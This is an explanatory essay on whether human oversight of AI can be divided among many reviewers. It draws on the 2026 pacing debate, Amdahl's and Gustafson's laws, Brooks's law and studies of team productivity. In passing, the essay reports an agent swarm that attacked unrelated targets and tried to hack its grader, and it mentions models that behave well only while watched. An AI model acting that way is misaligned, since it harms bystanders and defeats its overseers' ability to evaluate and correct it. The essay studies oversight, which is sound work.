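# Serial limits on human understanding, and whether the oversight of AI can be divided among many people

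## What does it mean to say that adding people cannot speed up oversight?

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work people do to find out what an AI system does and why, and to decide whether to use it or develop it further. This work takes time, and AI companies release new models often. When a job takes too long, the usual response is to add people. Whether that would speed up oversight depends on how much of the work must wait for earlier steps to finish. Ten painters can cover a fence faster than one, but the first coat dries no faster, and nobody can start the second coat until it has dried. A step that cannot begin until an earlier one ends, like the second coat, is called a serial step.

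The claim that adding people cannot speed up oversight means that understanding a new AI system consists largely of steps that people must take in order, so the gain from extra people soon runs out. On this view, five people may be faster than one, but the work has a minimum time that no number of people can reduce. The rival view is that people can split oversight among many specialists, as they split other large technical work.

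### The debate on pacing

The question became pressing in 2026, when people inside the AI companies began to argue for slowing down. In July, employees of the companies that build the most advanced models (the "frontier") published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,386 signatories include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities may then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, rather than asking for a halt. These tools would give the world the option of slowing down to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight.

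Pacing, in this debate, means deliberately choosing how fast AI capabilities advance. Writers fill in the idea differently. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define it by the calendar: to pace is to moderate when AIs above a given level of capability come into being in a given jurisdiction. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of September, defines it by what people do in the meantime. Companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators have time to confirm that they have done so. (To align a model is, roughly, to get it to act on its developers' intentions and on decent values.)

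Amodei gives two reasons for coming round to this. The first is that, in his account, AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI models do a growing share of the work of building their successors. This is called recursive self-improvement, and Amodei fears that, left unchecked, it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A swarm of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that scored their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a swarm just as misaligned but more capable could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines.

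He also considers an old objection to slowing down, that there would be nothing useful to do with the extra time. He thinks this objection was sound in 2023, when people were already discussing a pause. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so studying them for such risks was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argues that current models are worth studying, and that the risk could fall greatly if researchers had "even an extra year or two" to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability.

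Pachocki (2026) of OpenAI takes a related view in *An Alien Mind*. He writes that the results of training become harder to interpret as systems grow more capable, and he expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on how far people can trust their monitoring of it. He sees coordinating to slow future development until people have built that trust as one of the main options.

Could ten times as many researchers do a year or two of work in a couple of months? The signatories of the July statement do not address this question. One of them, Edward Hughes, comes close in a personal comment about an understanding "that takes time to acquire", but he means understanding how whole societies use AI systems, not how a single model works. Some of the time that people want from pacing is for purposes other than oversight. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of giving society enough time to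 "harden" around new capabilities, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Extra reviewers would do little to speed that up, whether or not they could speed up oversight.

Anthropic has since added both time and people. It postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that it was moving more than 100 others. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that Amodei credited the delay with helping the company to shift staff towards security and to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Because Anthropic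 added time and staff together, we cannot tell from that figure which helped more.

Other measures only add time. Anthropic delayed the full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls, as CyberScoop reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for legal speed limits on recursive self-improvement, with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers may use a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one. Anthropic itself will try 14 days. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies be allowed to use a model for AI research only if its training ended perhaps nine months earlier. These waiting periods are mainly meant to keep AI from speeding up its own development too quickly, but they also determine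 how long people have to study a model before it helps build another. It is disputed whether a large staff can do in 14 days what a small one can do in 90.

Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months, and its overseers need six months to understand each one. By the time they understand a model, two successors exist. If six months is the minimum no matter how many people do the work, the company can understand each model before the next arrives only by building models more slowly. If the work takes six months only because the team is small, the company could hire enough people to finish in three months, or even three weeks, and keep its pace. Hiring might also shorten the work somewhat and then stop helping, in which case the company would have to slow down enough to make up the remaining time.

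### Four kinds of oversight work

"Oversight" covers several activities, and there is no reason to expect adding people to affect them all in the same way.

Comprehension means understanding how a system works well enough to predict and explain its behaviour in new cases. A tenant who understands the heating in an old house can say which rooms will go cold if someone shuts a certain valve, even if nobody has shut it before. Someone who has only memorised which radiators were warm last winter does not comprehend the system, because they cannot predict new cases. Comprehending an AI model would mean being able to say how it will behave in a situation no tester has tried, and why.

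Checking is testing an output or a claim against a stated criterion. A cashier who holds a banknote under an ultraviolet lamp is checking it, and doesn't need to know how the ink works. Much of the testing of AI models works the same way. A tester gives the model a list of dangerous requests and counts how many it refuses. The tester doesn't need the comprehension that may have gone into writing the list.

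Searching for flaws differs from checking in that nobody knows beforehand how many flaws there are or where they are. A proofreader who has found forty misprints in a book cannot tell from that alone whether any remain. The same is true of people who probe an AI model for ways to make it misbehave, or who search a company's systems for security holes.

Integration means combining several people's findings into one judgement about the whole system. Before an operation, a surgeon may have reports from a cardiologist and a radiologist, along with a set of blood tests. Each can be correct and reassuring while the operation is still a bad idea, because a drug the cardiologist recommends is dangerous for someone with the kidney result in the blood tests. Somebody has to consider the two facts together to see the danger. In AI oversight, integration happens when a developer or regulator has results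 from many tests and must decide whether to release the model.

A proofreader can catch misprints without following a book's argument, but will notice that chapter nine contradicts chapter two only after understanding both. The difficulty of finding a fault can therefore depend on how much the searcher must understand, and it is often unclear which kind of fault a given AI model contains.

### Elapsed time, person-hours and throughput

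"Faster" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a piece of work takes less calendar time from start to end (elapsed time), that it takes fewer hours when everyone's work is added together (person-hours), or that a group finishes more items in, say, a month, however long each item takes (throughput).

Long technical reports, which AI companies produce in large numbers, illustrate the difference. The first risk report Anthropic issued under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, is over a hundred pages long. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, cites Amodei's remark that the company's risk reports and model cards (documents that describe a model and its tests) already run to hundreds of pages.

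Suppose a report takes one careful reader thirty hours. Thirty people could each read a thirtieth of it and finish in an hour. The work would still take thirty person-hours, but the speed-up, which is the elapsed time for one person divided by the elapsed time for the group, would be thirty. However, nobody would have read the whole report. If an early page says that a test is valid only for models without internet access, and a table near the end applies the test to a model with access, every reader may find nothing wrong with their own pages.

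The thirty can try to repair this by talking to one another, but then they have to summarise what they read, guess which details matter to the others, and wait their turn. Coordination cost is the time that members of a group spend informing and waiting for one another, and here it adds to the thirty hours of reading. It is hard to say how much they would have to talk before at least one of them understood the material as well as a single reader does after thirty hours. It might take another hour, or so long that one of them would do better to read the whole thing.

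Some tasks can be divided among many people without losing anything. If the task is to find spelling mistakes, or to confirm that each table adds up, thirty people who each check a thirtieth of the material can finish in one hour work that would take one person thirty hours.

The same thirty people could instead each read a different report from beginning to end. In a month of 160 working hours, one reader finishes about five reports and thirty readers finish 160. Throughput rises thirtyfold, but each report still takes thirty hours to read. The company in the earlier case could likewise set up two teams of overseers and start them three months apart. One team or the other would then finish a study every three months, as often as new models appear, so there would be no backlog. Each study would still arrive six months after its model, when two successors had already been built. Hiring more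 people in this way lets oversight keep up with the number of systems, but it doesn't help anyone understand a particular system sooner. That delay matters most when developers use each model to build the next.

### The case that understanding sets a minimum time

People come to understand an unfamiliar system in rounds. They watch what it does, form an idea of why, devise a test that could prove the idea wrong, and use the result to choose the next test. Nobody can run the fourth test early, because its design depends on the result of the third. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, makes this point about research in general, using the example of a robot factory. However many engineers join the team, they will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements,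 implement them and test them, probably several times over. With today's tools, Trammell writes, "no headcount can eliminate the time needed for these sequential steps".

Someone also has to understand the work. Newcomers need time to learn it, and teaching them takes time from those who already know the system. As the group grows, its members have to avoid repeating one another's work, absorb one another's results and fit them together. Trammell counts this coordination as a limit separate from the sequence of experiments.

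Oversight of AI models may be especially hard to divide. An aircraft comes with drawings that show where one part ends and the next begins, so a manager can assign the parts to different people. According to Pachocki, developers grow an AI model more than they design it, by repeating a simple optimisation step a vast number of times. They can discover small mechanisms inside the result, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but its overall behaviour escapes any description that people can fully understand. The model may therefore have no natural parts to assign. The faults that people fear most, such as a model behaving well only while it believes somebody is watching, may also not lie in any one part. To recognise such a fault, a person who had worked through findings from many places would have to connect them. If this is right, a company that doubles its safety staff without slowing development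 will produce more findings but won't understand its models any sooner.

### The case that oversight can be divided

Those who think oversight can be divided argue that its purpose is to decide whether to use a system or develop it further, and that people make sound decisions every day about things no single person understands, such as passenger aircraft. On this view, such a decision requires competent people to examine each thing that could go wrong and somebody to collect their answers. Much of that work is checking and searching for flaws, where having more people plainly helps. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in a note of September 2026, calls the human bottleneck in AI development "essential for remaining in control", but does not think that people must take part in every task. He thinks it is sufficient to have enough points of contact for oversight across the whole process,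 given proper investment in human understanding and in methods of control.

Several proposals for pacing already assume a division of labour. Lifland and colleagues think the best option in principle is a maximum level of risk that an ecosystem of outside risk assessors would enforce. Pachocki suggests that a network of third-party auditors could hold companies to safety standards. Anthropic now gives several outside organisations much the same access to its models as its own employees have.

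Trammell also answers the argument from sequence. How much of a job people can do in parallel depends on their tools. With a sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line, the engineers in the robot factory could test many changes at once, which would shorten the minimum time. On this view, the time it takes to understand an AI model today depends on today's methods, and better methods would let more people share the work. Trammell thinks that in the past, the tools for dividing research have usually improved quickly enough that a shortage of researchers limited progress more than the need to work in sequence did.

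A shortage of overseers would not be surprising, because the amount of work to oversee is growing fast. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If the number of reviewers has not grown to match, reviews may be slow only because there are too few reviewers, not because of a limit on human understanding.

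Both sides can accept that thirty people test a model against thirty criteria sooner than one person does. They disagree mainly about what the person who receives the thirty results must do with them. If that person can take each finding on trust and add them up, oversight can be divided well. If the person must first understand how the findings bear on one another, which may mean retracing much of the work behind them, then oversight takes at least as long as reaching that understanding, however many specialists contribute.

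## How much faster can a group go when some steps must follow others?

Even a small share of work that people must do in order limits how much a group can gain. Suppose that a review of a new AI model takes one person 1,000 hours. For 900 of those hours the reviewer does things that colleagues could do at the same time, such as running separate tests. The other 100 hours form a chain, in which each test depends on the result of the one before. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from a real review.)

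Ten people can share the 900 hours and spend 90 each, but the chain still takes 100 hours, so the review takes 190 hours. With a hundred people it takes 109. With 900 people, each does one hour of the shared work and the review takes 101 hours, and adding more people can't bring it below 100.

### Amdahl's law

The same reasoning works for any job. Call the serial share s, and let the whole job take one person one unit of time. A group of N people needs s for the serial steps and (1 − s)/N for everything else, which gives

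speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

In the example s is 0.1, so ten people get a speed-up of about 5.3 and a hundred people get about 9.2. As N grows, (1 − s)/N shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s, which here is ten. The limit would be a hundred if one hour in a hundred were serial, and two if half the work were serial.

The formula is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, whose short paper arguing against building computers with many processors contains no equations (Amdahl 1967). About 40% of the instructions computers executed were for "data management housekeeping", and this share had barely changed in ten years. Amdahl thought that a special-purpose machine might halve it, but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Because the housekeeping seemed to be sequential, it would alone limit the speedup from extra processors to between five and seven times. (Half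 of 40% is a serial share of 20%, for which the limit is five. A third of 40% gives a limit of seven and a half.) He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much.

The same holds for the review. Once a hundred people are working on it, hiring 900 more saves about eight hours. Turning half of the chain into work that people can share would instead let the original hundred finish in just under 60 hours, a saving of about 50.

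While one member of a team of ten works through the chain, the other nine wait a total of 900 hours. They can spend that time reviewing a second model if the company has one. Amdahl's law therefore limits how soon a group can finish one job much more than how many jobs it can finish in a year.

### The time people spend on one another

In Amdahl's formula an extra person never does any harm, because it leaves out coordination cost. Amdahl knew that this cost existed. He estimated that two processors sharing a memory would deliver only about 1.8 times the performance of one, since they would sometimes need the same part of the memory at the same moment. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, sets out a formula that includes such effects, the universal scalability law:

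speed-up = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

Here σ (sigma) is the serial share, the same as s. The new number, κ (kappa), measures the time processors spend getting their copies of shared data to match again. If κ is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's. Otherwise, the last term grows with the number of pairs in the group, and beyond a certain size each added processor slows the group down.

If σ stays at 0.1 and κ is 0.001, again only for illustration, the review takes 100 + 900/N + (N − 1) hours of elapsed time. The last term adds an hour for each person who joins, as if every member had to spend one hour with every colleague to keep up with what the others have found. The fastest team has √((1 − σ)/κ) = 30 members. They spend 100 hours on the chain, 30 on their portions of the shared work and 29 keeping up with one another, for a total of 159. A team of 100 takes 208 hours, longer than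 a team of ten.

| People | Hours, counting serial steps only | Hours, counting serial steps and coordination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 190 | 199 |
| 30 | 130 | 159 |
| 100 | 109 | 208 |
| 1,000 | 101 | 1,100 |

Gunther worked this out for computers, but he compares the last term to the software engineer Fred Brooks's observation that adding people to a late project makes it later. Wide Awake Developers' *Coherence Penalty for Humans* (2018), a post on a software blog, extends the comparison by treating κ as the time that team members spend re-establishing a shared view of their work. Half a dozen people in one room may need only a weekly whiteboard session, while a large team across several time zones needs documents, walkthroughs and presentations. Distance matters less if each member works on one service that receives and produces data in fixed formats, because members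 then have to confer only when a format changes. The post recommends splitting the system and the team along the boundaries between services, and announcing changes to everybody at once rather than in one-to-one conversations. This is an analogy, backed by the writer's experience of teams that felt as if they would move twice as fast with half the people.

If overseers followed this advice and cut each exchange from an hour to fifteen minutes, the fastest team would double to 60 people and finish in about 130 hours. Written reports would spare people from repeating themselves, but each member of a team of 100 would still have to read 99 colleagues' findings, unless it were safe to ignore most of them. In software, fixed formats make that safe. Reviewers who run separate tests against separate criteria may also have little to tell one another, in which case κ is close to zero. People trying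 to work out why a model behaves as it does may not know which findings are related until they compare them, so κ could be large for them.

Gunther's paper also helps in thinking about where σ comes from. He proves that these formulas describe the worst case of a queueing problem in which a single repairman mends factory machines one at a time. The worst case occurs when all the machines break down together. In a review, the repairman might be a senior researcher who has to approve each new experiment. Some of what looks like a chain of reasoning would then be a queue, and the company could shorten it by appointing a second senior researcher. The reviewers could also stagger their requests, which according to Gunther is enough to exceed the speedup that Amdahl's law predicts. Neither measure helps if people are waiting because the next test depends on the result of the last one.

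### Larger jobs in the same time

John Gustafson, who worked with a computer of 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, thought that Amdahl's law had made people too pessimistic. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, points out that people with a more powerful computer rarely run the same problem in less time. They run a bigger problem, for instance a simulation with a finer grid, and let it take as long as before. The serial parts, such as loading the program, hardly grow with the size of the problem, so they become a smaller share of the work. If s′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, then

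scaled speed-up = s′ + (1 − s′)N

which has no upper limit. Gustafson, Montry and Benner, in *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube*, measured the difference on problems in wave mechanics, fluid dynamics and structural analysis. When the size of the problem stayed fixed, the machine was 502 to 637 times as fast as a single processor. When the problem grew along with the number of processors, it was 1,009 to 1,020 times as fast.

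Amdahl's and Gustafson's laws appear to conflict only because they define the serial share differently, as *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains with an example. Ten processors spend 60% of the elapsed time on serial work and 40% on parallel work. Gustafson's formula gives a speed-up of 4.6. Putting 0.6 into Amdahl's formula gives 1.6, but this is a mistake, because that formula needs the serial share when one processor does everything. A single processor would need 0.6 units of time for the serial work and 4 units for the rest, so its serial share is 0.6/4.6, or 13%. With that share, Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6.

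If the reviewers instead have a fixed 1,000 hours, and the chain still takes 100 of them, ten people can do 9,100 hours' worth of work and a hundred people can do 90,100. The hundred could try the model on a hundred times as many cases as one person. Gustafson's reply is about throughput. It gives a good reason to hire more people to check models and search them for flaws, but nobody learns anything about the model sooner, since the review lasts 1,000 hours however many people take part.

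It also depends on the chain staying the same length as the job grows. A program with a finer grid takes no longer to load, but a person combining the findings of a hundred reviewers has more to think about than one combining the findings of ten. If this work grows in proportion to the findings, the serial share stays at a tenth however large the review becomes, and the group can again go at most ten times faster.

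### Duplicated work

Growth economists describe the returns to extra researchers with a different curve. In models that build on Jones (1995), *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, the rate at which an economy produces new ideas is proportional to research effort raised to a power λ (lambda), which is at most one. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, attribute a λ below one to duplication, which they call the "stepping on toes effect". Two researchers may unknowingly make the same improvement to inkjet printers, or several firms may race for one patent. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, speed grows with the square root of effort, so doubling the speed takes four times as many people, and a tenfold speed-up takes a hundred times as many.

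If the 1,000-hour review followed this curve with λ at 0.5, ten people would need 316 hours, far more than the 190 that Amdahl's law gives. A hundred people would need 100 hours, close to Amdahl's 109. Ten thousand people would finish in ten hours, which Amdahl's law rules out. The economists' curve gets flatter but keeps falling toward zero. Because the two curves nearly meet at around a hundred people, a company that had only tried teams of about that size could not tell whether a much larger team would be much faster.

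Jones and Williams describe whole economies, in which most researchers work on different problems, so their exponent may be a poor guide to one team studying one AI model. Another of their results carries over to oversight more easily. After fitting their model to data, they found that an economy left to itself typically does too little research, even though duplication lowers the value of additional research. Similarly, a company may have too few overseers even if each new one contributes less than the last.

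### A ceiling set by tools

Trammell objects that the economists' curve allows any speed of progress, given enough researchers. Trammell therefore caps useful research input at whichever is scarcer, the researchers and their equipment or the "parallelization technology" that people need to divide their work, carry it out, coordinate it and put it back together. When the technology is scarcer, adding researchers does not help until it improves.

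Trammell considers AI research after AI has automated it, when the number of artificial researchers could grow explosively. Progress then depends on how fast the technology for dividing work improves. If it improves at least as fast as research input grows, the cap never matters and progress accelerates as the usual models predict. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. In the remaining case, it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, and automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

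Trammell does not apply this to human oversight, so what follows is an inference. Suppose that with today's methods only 20 people can usefully share the 900 hours. The review would then take 145 hours, and adding more people would not shorten it. If better methods made room for 60 people, it would take 115 hours. A tool that let reviewers try many explanations at once could do more, because it would shorten the chain of sequential steps. Over several years, hiring can keep reviews from getting longer only if such methods improve as fast as models become harder to understand. Otherwise, reviews will take longer however many people the company employs.

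Trammell calls the strength of the cap an important empirical question that people have barely studied. He suggests, for example, giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem to see when the extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. A company could do the same with human reviewers, though it would cost much more.

### Does human effort grow with the size of the task?

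Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, asks how much human work remains when AI agents carry out most of a task. Liang treats a task as E small decisions. For a fraction ν (nu) of them, the agent cannot guess what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. The person also checks the output, corrects errors and breaks the task into pieces. Each kind of effort is proportional to E, so the total is too. Better agents reduce the human effort per decision, but a task twice as large still takes twice the effort. Liang also predicts that human effort either grows in proportion to the task or, if the agent can handle everything, stays constant, with nothing in between.

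For oversight, this would suggest that an AI model with twice as much to understand takes twice as many person-hours to review, whatever tools the reviewers have. But the paper's mathematical model is not evidence for that, because the linearity follows from its assumptions that each decision takes a fixed amount of effort and that a constant share of decisions are novel. Liang calls the linearity "essentially bookkeeping". In the paper's simulations, effort grows as E to a power between 0.999 and 1.004, but the simulations use the same assumptions.

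Liang gives three conditions under which the result would fail. If decisions form a hierarchy, one choice at the top can settle many below it, and the effort of specifying them may grow more slowly than the task. If a machine can test the output, as it can test a proof or a program, the effort of checking may stop growing. And if the agent learns during the task, so that the share of novel decisions falls in inverse proportion to the time spent, the effort of specifying grows only with the logarithm of the task's size. Liang considers this last failure the most likely.

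People who review an AI model may well break these assumptions, because they learn as they go. A reviewer who understands one general mechanism can predict many behaviours without studying each separately. This helps less if the model's behaviours have few causes in common, since reviewers would then have to study them one by one, and their effort would grow much as Liang describes.

Even if it does, the effort is measured in person-hours, which people may be able to share. Liang's formula for a team of n people with agents divides all the human effort by n and adds coordination time proportional to n. It has no serial term, although Liang argues elsewhere that insights must come in sequence. With 1,000 hours of effort and one hour of coordination per member, the fastest team has about 32 people and finishes in about 63 hours, well below the 100-hour minimum in the original example. A job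 four times as large takes only twice as long, because the fastest team for it is also twice as large. Liang's model therefore does not support the view that understanding has a minimum time.

Under the formula, faster agents can be a reason to hire fewer people. In Liang's illustration, the best team size falls from 100 people to 18 when each person has agents that work ten times as fast, because everyone then produces more for the others to integrate. These sizes depend on how much effort coordination takes, which Liang assumed rather than measured.

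### Rotating teams

Even if each review has a minimum length, a company can cover every new model by starting several teams at staggered times. If a new model appears every two months and takes six months to understand, three teams are enough. The first starts on the January model, the second on the March model and the third on the May model. In July the first team is free to take the next one.

The number of teams follows from Little's law, a rule from queueing theory that Gunther also uses. The average number of reviews in progress equals the number of models arriving per month times the number of months each review takes. Half a model per month times six months is three reviews, so a fourth team would have nothing to do.

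The company still does not understand the January model until July, when its third successor arrives. If models appeared every month, the company would need six teams, and it would understand each model only when the sixth successor arrived.

Keeping up even in this limited sense requires the staff to grow along with the work. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that proper review is possible only while the number of items, multiplied by the hours each needs, stays within the reviewers' available hours. Hiring tends to add a roughly constant number of hours each year, while the load can grow by a constant percentage. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff once delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito has in mind patent offices, courts and scientific journals, to which anybody can submit work, and presents the inequality as a hypothesis that has yet to be calibrated. An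 AI company is in a better position because it chooses how many models to build. If it released one every six months, a single team could understand each model by the time the next one appeared.

So far we have assumed that each model is entirely new to its reviewers. In practice, a model may have much in common with the one before it, so some of what people learned about the old one still holds. Suppose 80% of it does, and the team needs time only for the rest. A team that already understands the current model would need a fifth of six months, or about five weeks, to understand the next, and would finish before another appeared. One team could then do the work of three, without the long delay.

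A company that has fallen behind would gain less at first. When the July model arrives, the only model anybody fully understands is January's, three releases back. About half of that knowledge still holds, so the new study takes about three months instead of five weeks. The team could use what colleagues partway through studying the March and May models have learned, but that would take more coordination. In either case, the reviewers must also find out which part of their knowledge still holds. If that requires repeating most of the old tests and thinking through the results again, much of the saving disappears.

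## Why can adding people to a late project delay it, and do the data bear this out?

The formulas so far compare teams whose members all know the work from the first day. But a company that has fallen behind usually has to add people in the middle of a job, which creates problems of its own. Fred Brooks learned this while managing OS/360, the operating system for a family of IBM computers in the 1960s. More than 1,000 people worked on it at its peak, but it was late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, first published in 1975, Brooks (1995) summed up the experience in what he named Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Even then, he called this an outrageous oversimplification.

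### What a newcomer costs

Cotton pickers need nothing from one another, so twice as many of them can pick a field in half the time. Brooks thought programming was different, first because newcomers have to learn the technology, the aims of the project and the plan of work. This ramp-up also takes time from the experienced people who teach them. Good documentation doesn't remove the need for it. Brooks had watched about half a dozen attempts to move a project from one laboratory to another, and each time the new team in effect started over, even though it had the documentation, some advanced designs and some of the original staff.

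The manager also has to divide the work again. If three people have each taken a third of a program and two more join, the manager must redivide the program into fifths. Some finished work is wasted, and testing the parts together takes longer.

Finally, a larger team has to communicate more. If every part of the work affects every other part, each pair of people has to coordinate, and n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people form 45 pairs and fifty form 1,225. The last term in Gunther's formula grows in the same way. If each pair talks for 15 minutes a week, each person spends a little over two hours a week talking in a team of ten, and more than twelve in a team of fifty.

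Brooks gives an example in which three people have four months for a job of 12 person-months. The first month's work takes them two months. Nine person-months of work remain, with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One experienced member spends the third month training them while the other two carry on. At the end of that month, seven person-months of work remain, which five trained people could finish in 1.4 months. The project would take 4.4 months in total, compared with five months for the original three.

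So ramp-up alone does not make this project later. Brooks concludes that the product is just as late as if nobody had joined, because he also counts the extra work of dividing the tasks again and testing for longer, for which he gives no figure. That extra work would have to reach three person-months, a quarter of the original job, to cancel the benefit of the two newcomers.

### When newcomers repay their cost

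Whether extra people help depends a great deal on how much work is left. Suppose that four people are reviewing an AI model and two more join. For four weeks the newcomers contribute nothing, and each takes up half of an experienced reviewer's time. After that they work as well as anybody. (These figures are again only illustrative.)

| Weeks after the newcomers join | Person-weeks of review done by the original four alone | Person-weeks of review done by the team of six |
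|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 |
| 6 | 24 | 24 |
| 8 | 32 | 36 |
| 10 | 40 | 48 |

After six weeks, the team has done as much work as it would have without the newcomers. If only 20 person-weeks of work remained when they joined, they lengthen the review from 5 weeks to 5.3. If 40 remained, they shorten it from 10 weeks to 8.7, but the company pays for 52 person-weeks instead of 40. If redividing the work uses up another four person-weeks, the team takes eight weeks to catch up instead of six.

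A simulation can run the same late project with and without extra staff, which is impossible with a real project. In *The dynamics of software project staffing*, Abdel-Hamid (1989) used a detailed computer model of software development to simulate the staffing of an actual project and test how far people and months were interchangeable. Brooks reports that Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick, in a 1991 book, concluded from such simulations that adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but does not always make it later. They also concluded that adding people early is much safer, because the immediate loss of progress takes weeks to make up.

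The small example above shows the same pattern for much the same reason. Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's simulation shows what follows from assuming that newcomers take time to learn and that colleagues have to train them. Richard Stutzke compared his simpler model, which Brooks also describes, with a real project that slipped halfway through, doubled its staff and still met its original date. Neither model includes the effort of dividing the work again, and Stutzke's leaves out communication as a minor effect. Brooks accepted these qualifications in 1995 but kept the law as a rule of thumb, to stop managers from automatically adding people to a late project.

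McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, thinks even the rule of thumb is misleading, because it holds only near the end of a project and managers are bad at knowing when they are near the end. Most projects, he writes, seem 90% complete for the last half of their duration. A manager who believes three weeks remain turns down extra people, and six months later wishes they had joined. If the manager does add people and the project misses its revised date, the newcomers get the blame, although the date may never have been realistic. Meyer (2019), in *A theorem of software engineering*, adds that what Brooks described is bad management, and that a competent manager can improve a project by expanding the team.

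McConnell also finds it absurd that newcomers should need a month of training to join a two-month-old project. This objection is weaker for oversight, because a programmer who joins after two months has to catch up on two months of other people's work, but a new reviewer also has to learn about the AI model, which may be much harder to understand than anything the other reviewers have written about it.

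Brooks also cites a study by Barry Boehm that gives better evidence for a minimum time than the simulations do. Boehm examined 63 software projects, mostly in aerospace, and found that the cheapest schedule in months is about 2.5 times the cube root of the effort in person-months. A job of 1,000 person-months should therefore take 25 months, with 40 people on average. However many people worked on them, hardly any projects succeeded in less than three-quarters of the cheapest schedule, or about 19 months for this job. The formula also implies that a job eight times as large takes only twice as long, so the larger job can make good use of more people.

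### The surgical team

Brooks still thought large systems needed many people. Even by his own generous estimate, ten excellent programmers would have taken ten years to write OS/360. He wanted to use many people without having many minds design the same thing, and he favoured Harlan Mills's proposal to give each part of a large job to a group organised like a surgical team.

One person, the surgeon, designs, writes, tests and documents the program. A copilot knows all the code and advises on the design, but the surgeon doesn't have to take the advice. An administrator handles money, staff and office space, an editor improves the documentation, and a clerk keeps the records. The helpers mostly need to talk to the surgeon, so communication grows far more slowly than the number of pairs of people.

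A review of an AI model could work in the same way, with one person forming the overall judgement while others run tests, prepare data and keep records. This would save the time the lead reviewer now spends on those tasks, but it would not shorten the time they need to think about the results.

### Does output per person fall as teams grow?

Open-source projects, whose code anybody can read and offer to improve, keep a public record of who changed what and when. Researchers can therefore compare a team's size with its output. Two groups at ETH Zurich did this and came to opposite conclusions.

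Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, studied 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. For each five-day window in a project's history, they compared the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, with the number of active contributors. On average, output grew as the number of active contributors to the power 4/3, so doubling the group multiplied output by about 2.5 and raised output per person by 26%. They suggest that one commit often prompts another, for instance when somebody else fixes a bug it contains. A few people also do a very large share of the work, and a bigger group is more likely to include one of them. The effect was weaker in large groups, and Sornette and his coauthors acknowledge that they studied successful projects.

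The other group, around Ingo Scholtes, studied 58 projects with more than 50 contributors each. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) describes how this group divided the number of characters changed each week by the number of people who had contributed in the past 295 days. Output per person fell with team size in all 58 projects.

In their reply, *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), Maillart and Sornette pointed to the different samples as an explanation. Their own projects were randomly selected and mostly small, while Scholtes's came from the hundred most popular on GitHub, a website that hosts code. Gut and Goldman tested this explanation by applying each group's method to the other's projects. With Sornette's method, output per person rose with team size in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects. With Scholtes's method, output per person fell as teams grew in 130 of the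 159 Sornette projects that they could trace. The results therefore depended somewhat on the choice of projects, but much more on the method.

The results may differ partly because the methods count different people as team members. Sornette's five-day window excludes a newcomer who spends a week reading code and changes nothing, so it misses much of the time newcomers spend learning. Before a release, more people may be active and each may do more, which would make large groups look productive even if nobody helped anybody else. With a 295-day window, someone who corrected a single line in January still counts as a member in September. Popular projects attract many such people, who lower the average output per person without slowing anybody down. Scholtes's group still found a decline after removing people who had contributed only once, so one-time contributors don't fully explain it. Gut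 and Goldman left open how much the length of the windows matters.

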